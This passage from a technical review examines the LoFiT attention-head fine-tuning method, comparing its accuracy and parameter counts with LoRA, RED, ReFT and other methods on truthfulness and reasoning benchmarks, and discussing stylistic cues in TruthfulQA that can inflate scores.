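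Zhan and colleagues found much larger gains on reasoning. They applied steering learned on TruthfulQA to Llama 2-7B-Chat, with no further tuning, and tested it on CLUTRR and MQuAKE. LoFiT raised exact-match accuracy from 38.0 to 59.8 percent on CLUTRR and from 21.0 to 40.5 percent on MQuAKE. Greater truthfulness is unlikely to explain the CLUTRR gain, since that test asks for inferences about invented families. Exact match depends on how a model phrases its answer, so the offsets may have raised scores by making the chat model's replies shorter or more direct, but Zhan and colleagues did not test this.

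### What TruthfulQA may teach

Because LoFiT trains and tests on the same benchmark, any pattern that distinguishes TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones can raise the score, even if it has nothing to do with truth. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without access to the questions. The tree relies on comparing the options with each other, which LoFiT's evaluation doesn't allow.

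The benchmark's creators kept the answers in the revised, two-answer version similar in length and format where possible. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* argued that past results were probably valid, since nearly all models did better with two options than with many and so were not getting useful hints from the extra ones. But that comparison used general-purpose models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model tuned on hundreds of the benchmark's own questions has far more opportunity to learn its patterns.

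Even the revised version has such patterns. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model on half the benchmark to pick the true answer from the two options without seeing the question. It was right 83 percent of the time on the other half. Some of that accuracy may reflect knowledge, because a statement like "Watermelon seeds are poisonous" is recognizably false on its own.

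*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple classifier whose only inputs were six features of an answer's wording, so it could not use factual knowledge. The features cover negation, hedging, answer length, word length and repetition. The classifier labeled answers as true or false with 68.9 percent accuracy, where guessing would get 50 percent. The number of negations mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5 percent without it. According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones.

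The classifier reads one answer at a time, so scoring answers separately, as MC1 does, doesn't remove these cues. Namjoo and colleagues note that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, so the cue is partly legitimate. They also warn that training on a benchmark like this can raise the score without improving the ability it is supposed to measure.

Their most direct evidence comes from 131 new misconception questions in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and extra length. A Llama-3.2-3B classifier trained on the full TruthfulQA got only 26.7 percent right, far worse than guessing, apparently because it had learned the style of true answers. Training it on a cleaned subset of 476 questions raised its accuracy to 45.0 percent.

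LoFiT could learn the same style. A constant vector can make "no" or a qualifying phrase more probable on every question, and that alone would lower the DPO loss on many pairs, even though the vector can't encode which answer is true for a particular question. Yin and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain comes from this change in style.

Yin and colleagues translated some of the offsets into words, using the matrix that normally turns the model's last internal vector into token probabilities. In Llama 2-7B tuned on TruthfulQA, the top words for one head included "actual" and "Actually", and those for another included "except", "rare" and "rarely". People use such words to correct or qualify claims, which fits the concern about style. After tuning on CLUTRR, several heads gave family words such as "cousin", "uncle" and "ancest", some of which never appear in the training data. The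 paper shows only seven heads, and the lists also contain fragments with no clear meaning, so this is only weak evidence of what the offsets do.

A general push toward "no" and "rarely" can't explain every correction, though. In the sample answers that Yin and colleagues print, the original Llama 2-13B says that the red liquid in a cooked steak is blood, while the LoFiT version says it is most likely myoglobin. The original Llama 2-7B names George Lucas as the director of *Return of the Jedi*, while the LoFiT version gives the correct answer, Richard Marquand. A few selected examples can't show how common such corrections are, but testing LoFiT on the 131 reversed questions would help separate them from the change in style.

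### One vector for every question

LoFiT and ITI each add the same vector for every question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *IDEEA* that this is a basic limitation, because activations for true answers form several groups and a single direction can't lead to all of them. A confident statement, a careful hedge and a refusal may all count as truthful. Adding the same vector every time may push many answers toward whichever of these the model produces most easily, often "I have no comment."

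The IDEEA method sorts each head's activations for true answers into two to six clusters, does the same for false answers, and pairs the clusters, with each pair giving one direction. As the model writes, IDEEA picks the direction that best suits the head's current output. On free-form TruthfulQA answers from six models, the better of two versions raised the product of truth and informativeness by 34.2 percent on average relative to the original model, compared with 16.2 percent for ITI.

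On Llama 2-7B-Chat-style question answering, the difference showed up mainly in uninformative answers. For their Llama 2 7B model, ITI raised the share of such answers from 37.0 to 45.1 percent, while IDEEA cut it to 15.2. (Wang and colleagues attribute ITI's result to more refusals, but their own figures show refusals falling from 36.5 to 30.6 percent.)

A third method, spectral editing of activations (SEA), scored best on two of the six models. SEA applies the same transformation to every input, but it removes part of each activation instead of adding a constant, so the size and direction of the change still vary with the input. Its results are therefore consistent with the argument.

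Wang and colleagues did not test LoFiT, because they compared only methods that compute their vectors without training. The objection applies to LoFiT in principle, but a trained offset may suffer less. ITI's vector is an average computed without regard to its effect on the model, whereas LoFiT's is trained to work across all the training questions at once. In the GPT-4 evaluation, ITI reduced informativeness by 11.3 points on Llama 2-7B and 15.4 on Llama 2-13B, while LoFiT reduced it by 5.2 and 3.2.

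## Accuracy and parameter counts against ReFT, LoRA and RED

Most of LoFiT's lead over ITI comes from training the vectors, so comparing it with other methods that train is a harder test. Yin and colleagues found that LoFiT does about as well as LoRA and RED on truthfulness and reasoning, and better than ReFT, with far fewer parameters. Other researchers have had more mixed results on newer models.

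### What each method trains

LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the rank, r. For a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, LoRA trains r(n_in + n_out) parameters instead of n_in × n_out. Yin and colleagues used rank 8 on the query and value projections in every layer. The query projection helps determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, so LoRA can redirect a head's attention. An offset added to the head's output can't do that in the same layer, because it is added after attention is computed.

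RED comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*. It trains a scaling vector and an offset vector together and keeps both:

z ← s ⊙ z + v

The original version of RED edits MLP outputs. Yin and colleagues wrote their own version because the official code was not yet available, and applied it to every attention head, which did better in their early trials. This version resembles LoFiT with its two stages merged into one and no head selection.

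ReFT is a family of methods that edit the residual stream. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, recommend a version called LoReFT, which changes a hidden state h as follows:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix whose r rows pick out r directions in the residual stream. Rh gives the current values along those directions, Wh + b gives the new values, and Rᵀ turns the difference back into a full-sized vector. The rest of h stays the same. For example, take h = (2, 5, −1) and a single direction, R = (1, 0, 0). If W = (0, 1, 1) and b = 3, the new value is 5 − 1 + 3 = 7, and h becomes (7, 5, −1).

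The new value depends on h, so LoReFT's edit can differ from question to question. If training made W equal to R, the edit would reduce to the constant Rᵀb, much like one of LoFiT's offsets. LoReFT's edits are more flexible in this respect, but they apply to fewer tokens. LoReFT edits only the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, and this affects the rest of the text only through attention to those tokens. LoFiT adds its offsets at every token, including each one the model generates.

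### Counting the parameters

In the comparison with ReFT, LoRA and RED, LoFiT tunes about 10 percent of the attention heads, or 96 of the 1,024 in Llama 2-7B.

| Method | Trained numbers in Llama 2-7B | Total | Multiple of LoFiT's offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, final offsets | 96 heads × 128 | 12,288 | 1 |
| LoFiT, both stages | 1,024 heads × 128, plus the offsets | 143,360 | 12 |
| RED | 1,024 heads × 128 × 2 | 262,144 | 21 |
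| LoReFT, rank 8 | 32 layers × (2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8) | 2,097,408 | 171 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 32 layers × 2 matrices × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 4,194,304 | 341 |

The paper's summary that LoFiT trains 20 to 200 times fewer parameters holds for RED and LoReFT, but LoRA trains 261 to 341 times as many parameters as LoFiT, depending on the model. These ratios exclude the 131,072 scaling values trained in the first stage. With those included, LoFiT trains a little over half as many parameters as RED and about 3 percent as many as LoRA.

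The clearest saving is in storage. At 16 bits per number, LoFiT's offsets take up about 25 kilobytes and the LoRA matrices about 8.4 megabytes. A thousand tuned versions of a model would need 25 megabytes for LoFiT and 8.4 gigabytes for LoRA. For a single version, both are very small compared with the model.

Training memory also falls, but by less than the parameter ratios suggest. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient for every trained parameter. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives LoRA's memory use as three numbers per trained parameter. At 32 bits each, that is about 50 megabytes for LoRA on Llama 2-7B. The model's weights alone take up about 27 gigabytes at the same precision, so moving from LoRA to LoFiT can save only a fraction of a percent of the total. Similarly, Hu and colleagues report that, compared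 with full fine-tuning of GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 but GPU memory by only a factor of 3.

Training fewer parameters hardly reduces computation. Each training step still runs the text through the whole model, then passes gradients back through the frozen layers to the earliest head being trained. LoFiT also does this in two separate runs. After training, LoRA adds no more delay than LoFiT, because the product of its low-rank matrices can be merged into the model's weights.

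### Scores on truthfulness and reasoning

Yin and colleagues gave every method the same training data and averaged the results over two random seeds.

| Model | Method | MC1 | MC2 | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | RED | 60.5 | 78.2 | 71.9 | 90.2 | 75.2 |
| | LoRA | 60.8 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 92.9 | 77.1 |
| | ReFT | 46.8 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| | LoFiT | 60.2 | 78.3 | 73.7 | 91.2 | 75.9 |
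| Llama 2-7B | RED | 56.3 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| | LoRA | 52.6 | 71.5 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 72.6 |
| | ReFT | 48.6 | 68.8 | 77.2 | 87.6 | 70.5 |
| | LoFiT | 56.3 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 92.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | RED | 53.7 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 93.8 | 74.5 |
| | LoRA | 56.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 92.2 | 75.1 |
| | ReFT | 53.2 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 93.6 | 73.8 |
| | LoFiT | 57.0 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 92.2 | 75.6 |

LoFiT, LoRA and RED perform about equally. Each LoFiT score is within 3.7 points of the matching LoRA and RED scores, and which method scores higher varies by model and task. Matching LoRA is a good result for a method with so few parameters in its final form.

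LoFiT's average lead over ReFT comes entirely from TruthfulQA. Averaged over the three models, LoFiT is ahead by 8.3 points on TruthfulQA's MC1 and 6.1 on its MC2. On the reasoning tasks, it is 1.4 points behind on MQuAKE and 1.3 ahead on CLUTRR, so the differences nearly cancel. TruthfulQA supplies two of the four scores in the "Average" column, which makes the lead look broader than it is.

### Why ReFT trails on TruthfulQA

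Yin and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning ReFT, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for its results. They used the official LoReFT code and found in early trials that it was very sensitive to its settings. They then ran a grid search over the layers, rank, token positions, learning rate and batch size, using each dataset's validation data. For LoRA and RED, they chose the configuration in early trials and then searched only over learning rates.

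A grid search can still miss good settings, and the paper doesn't list the values searched. *ReFT* itself lists the large number of possible settings as a limitation. The setting selected for TruthfulQA was rank 4, with edits to only the first and last prompt tokens.

This choice of positions might explain the gap, since LoFiT's offsets also act on the answer's own tokens, whose probabilities determine MC1 and MC2. Wu, Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that LoReFT does worse on arithmetic, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because an edit to the prompt loses influence as the generated text gets longer. LLaMA-7B averaged 42.6 percent on arithmetic with LoReFT and 46.9 percent with LoRA. But this explanation may not apply to TruthfulQA, whose answers are short, and LoReFT beat LoRA in their instruction-following test, where answers can be long.

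TruthfulQA differed from the reasoning tasks in two other ways. Training on TruthfulQA used DPO, whereas training on MQuAKE and CLUTRR, where LoReFT kept up with LoFiT, used cross-entropy, as did the experiments in *ReFT*. The TruthfulQA test also added a standard introductory prompt, absent during training, before each question. Either difference could hurt a method that edits only two tokens. Running LoReFT at every token, or restricting LoFiT to the same prompt tokens, could isolate the effect of position, but Yin and colleagues tried neither.

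### Commonsense, math and the number of heads

Yin and colleagues also tested the two Llama models on four datasets commonly used for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. SIQA covers social situations, ARC-Challenge covers school science, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and SVAMP has math word problems. On Llama 2-7B, LoFiT averaged 60.7 percent, compared with 62.4 for RED, 62.0 for LoRA and 60.5 for ReFT. On Llama 2-13B, it averaged 69.1, behind LoRA's 70.4 but ahead of RED's 68.7 and ReFT's 67.9.

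The LoFiT paper suggests that these tasks draw on knowledge from pretraining, and that having more parameters to adjust helps more there than choosing good heads. That may be right, but the gaps are small. On Llama 2-7B, LoFiT trails by at most 4.4 points, on SVAMP, whose test set has only 300 problems.

A version of RED that tuned only the upper half of the layers averaged 58.9 and 66.9, about 2 points below LoFiT on each model. On Llama 2-7B it tuned 131,072 parameters, close to the total for LoFiT's two stages. LoFiT therefore seems to use a similar number of parameters more effectively, though restricting RED to the upper layers is a crude way to reduce its parameter count.

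When LoFiT used 10 percent of attention heads instead of 3 percent, its average over the three models rose from 88.7 to 91.8 on CLUTRR and from 73.0 to 74.6 on MQuAKE, but fell from 58.4 to 57.8 on TruthfulQA MC1. Yin and colleagues think that fewer than about 10,000 parameters are not enough to express what the reasoning tasks require. A smaller number seems to be enough for TruthfulQA. With 32 heads and 4,096 parameters, Llama 2-7B scored 58.1 on MC1, higher than LoRA did with 1,024 times as many parameters.

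### Very small training sets

Training few parameters might also protect LoFiT from overfitting when examples are scarce. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on MQuAKE and CLUTRR with training sets of different sizes. LoFiT did better than LoRA and RED with 100 examples or fewer, and the three were comparable with 300 to 1,000.

The advantage doesn't hold on every task. SIQA, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ had only 100 training examples each, and LoFiT's average on those three was slightly below LoRA's on both Llama models. Compared with RED's, it was 1.2 points lower on the smaller model and 0.7 higher on the larger one. The 100 examples don't include the separate validation sets that Yin and colleagues used to tune the settings, so someone with only 100 labeled examples in total would have to set some aside for validation.

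### A test with less tuning

*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* reports much worse results for LoFiT. Besides faulting the use of scaling to choose heads, Lai, Fraser and Titov object that LoFiT can't change its selection during training and that someone must choose the number of heads by hand. Their method, JoLA, learns the selection and the edits together:

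z ← (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

Here m is a scaling vector and a is an offset vector. Each head has two gates, g_m and g_a, with values between 0 and 1 that control how much of each edit is applied. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes most of them to exactly 0 during training, so the number of edited heads depends on the penalty's strength.

The tests used 200 training examples per task. The table gives average accuracy over eight commonsense datasets and over the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with ten options per question.

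| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B, commonsense | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 53.7 | 40.0 | 78.7 | 37.2 |
| RED | 46.2 | 37.3 | 71.5 | 38.8 |
| LoFiT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 69.9 | 43.1 |
| ReFT | 66.0 | 40.9 | 72.7 | 47.7 |
| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 78.3 | 46.2 |
| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 82.4 | 51.6 |

On the Llama model, LoFiT scores about 10 points lower than ReFT and LoRA on commonsense and 13 to 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro, where it does worse than the model without fine-tuning. Lai, Fraser and Titov had 26 tasks to cover, so they ran each baseline with five combinations of settings and reported the average rather than the best score. Their results show how well a method works without fitting its settings to the task, whereas Yin and colleagues measured how well it works after fitting them.

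LoFiT's settings were also a poor match for the original ones. Lai, Fraser and Titov list learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005 and head counts of 32, 64 and 128. Any five different combinations of these include at least two at the lower rate, which is a tenth of the smallest rate Yin and colleagues used for offset tuning. Lai and colleagues describe averaging across settings only for the baselines, so JoLA may not have had the same disadvantage. They list no settings for LoRA, whose good results they attribute to a well-tuned rank.

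A low learning rate can't fully explain the 12-point drop, because it would leave the model close to where it started. On the physics questions, LoFiT scored 7 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The tuned model probably often failed to answer in the required format, at least with some settings. Even so, a user without the time or data to tune LoFiT for each task could run into the same problem.

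Other experiments in the paper support parts of LoFiT's design. Editing attention heads worked better than editing bias terms, MLP layers or hidden states, and offsets contributed more than scaling. JoLA did worse without its gates, which is further evidence that selecting heads can help.

### Strong gains on one task, mixed transfer

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, trained LoFiT on more data and got better results. They reimplemented it for three Qwen2.5 models and trained it on 5,000 examples from αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. They also ran the official LoReFT code on the same examples, then tested both methods on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and BoolQ without further training.

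| Test | Model | No tuning | LoFiT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 1.5B | 50.8 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| αNLI | 3B | 66.6 | 78.3 | 50.9 (79.7 on rerun) |
| αNLI | 7B | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| HellaSwag | 1.5B | 74.1 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| HellaSwag | 7B | 86.0 | 83.4 | 64.5 |
| BoolQ | 1.5B | 72.2 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| BoolQ | 7B | 81.7 | 79.1 | 65.4 |

On αNLI, LoFiT came within 3.4 points of LoReFT's better result at every model size, with about 160 times fewer parameters. LoReFT was sensitive to the learning rate. With the 3B model, it did no better than guessing at the recommended rate but scored 79.7 at a third of that rate.

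LoFiT's two training runs need not take more compute than one. In a further test on the smallest model, Luo and colleagues used 1,250 examples to select heads and the other 3,750 for a single pass of offset tuning. LoFiT then scored 74.2, slightly more than the 72.6 it reached with the full procedure.

LoFiT did less well on transfer to other tasks, lowering accuracy in three of the four tests by 2.6 to 5.7 points, although LoReFT did worse in all four and lost as much as 21.5 points. Yin and colleagues had found no such losses after tuning Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA. The models, tasks and amounts of training data all differ, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

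Luo and colleagues also measured a less visible side effect. In the untuned 1.5B model, one fixed direction in the residual stream indicates whether the prompt contains enough information to answer the question. Given one prompt that does and one that doesn't, it ranks them correctly 96 percent of the time. With LoFiT's offsets in place, this fell to 78 percent, compared with 73 for LoReFT and 81 for LoRA. On the 3B model, LoFiT did the most damage of the three, lowering the figure from 97 to 86 percent, while LoReFT lowered it to 94 and LoRA left it unchanged. (LoRA had more training data, so the comparison isn't exact.)

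A small corrective network, trained to reconstruct the original activations from the edited ones, recovered 92 percent of LoFiT's loss on the 1.5B model and 77 percent on the 3B model. Training only a few thousand parameters can evidently change a model's activations considerably, so anyone who uses them to monitor a model would need to recheck the monitor after applying LoFiT.
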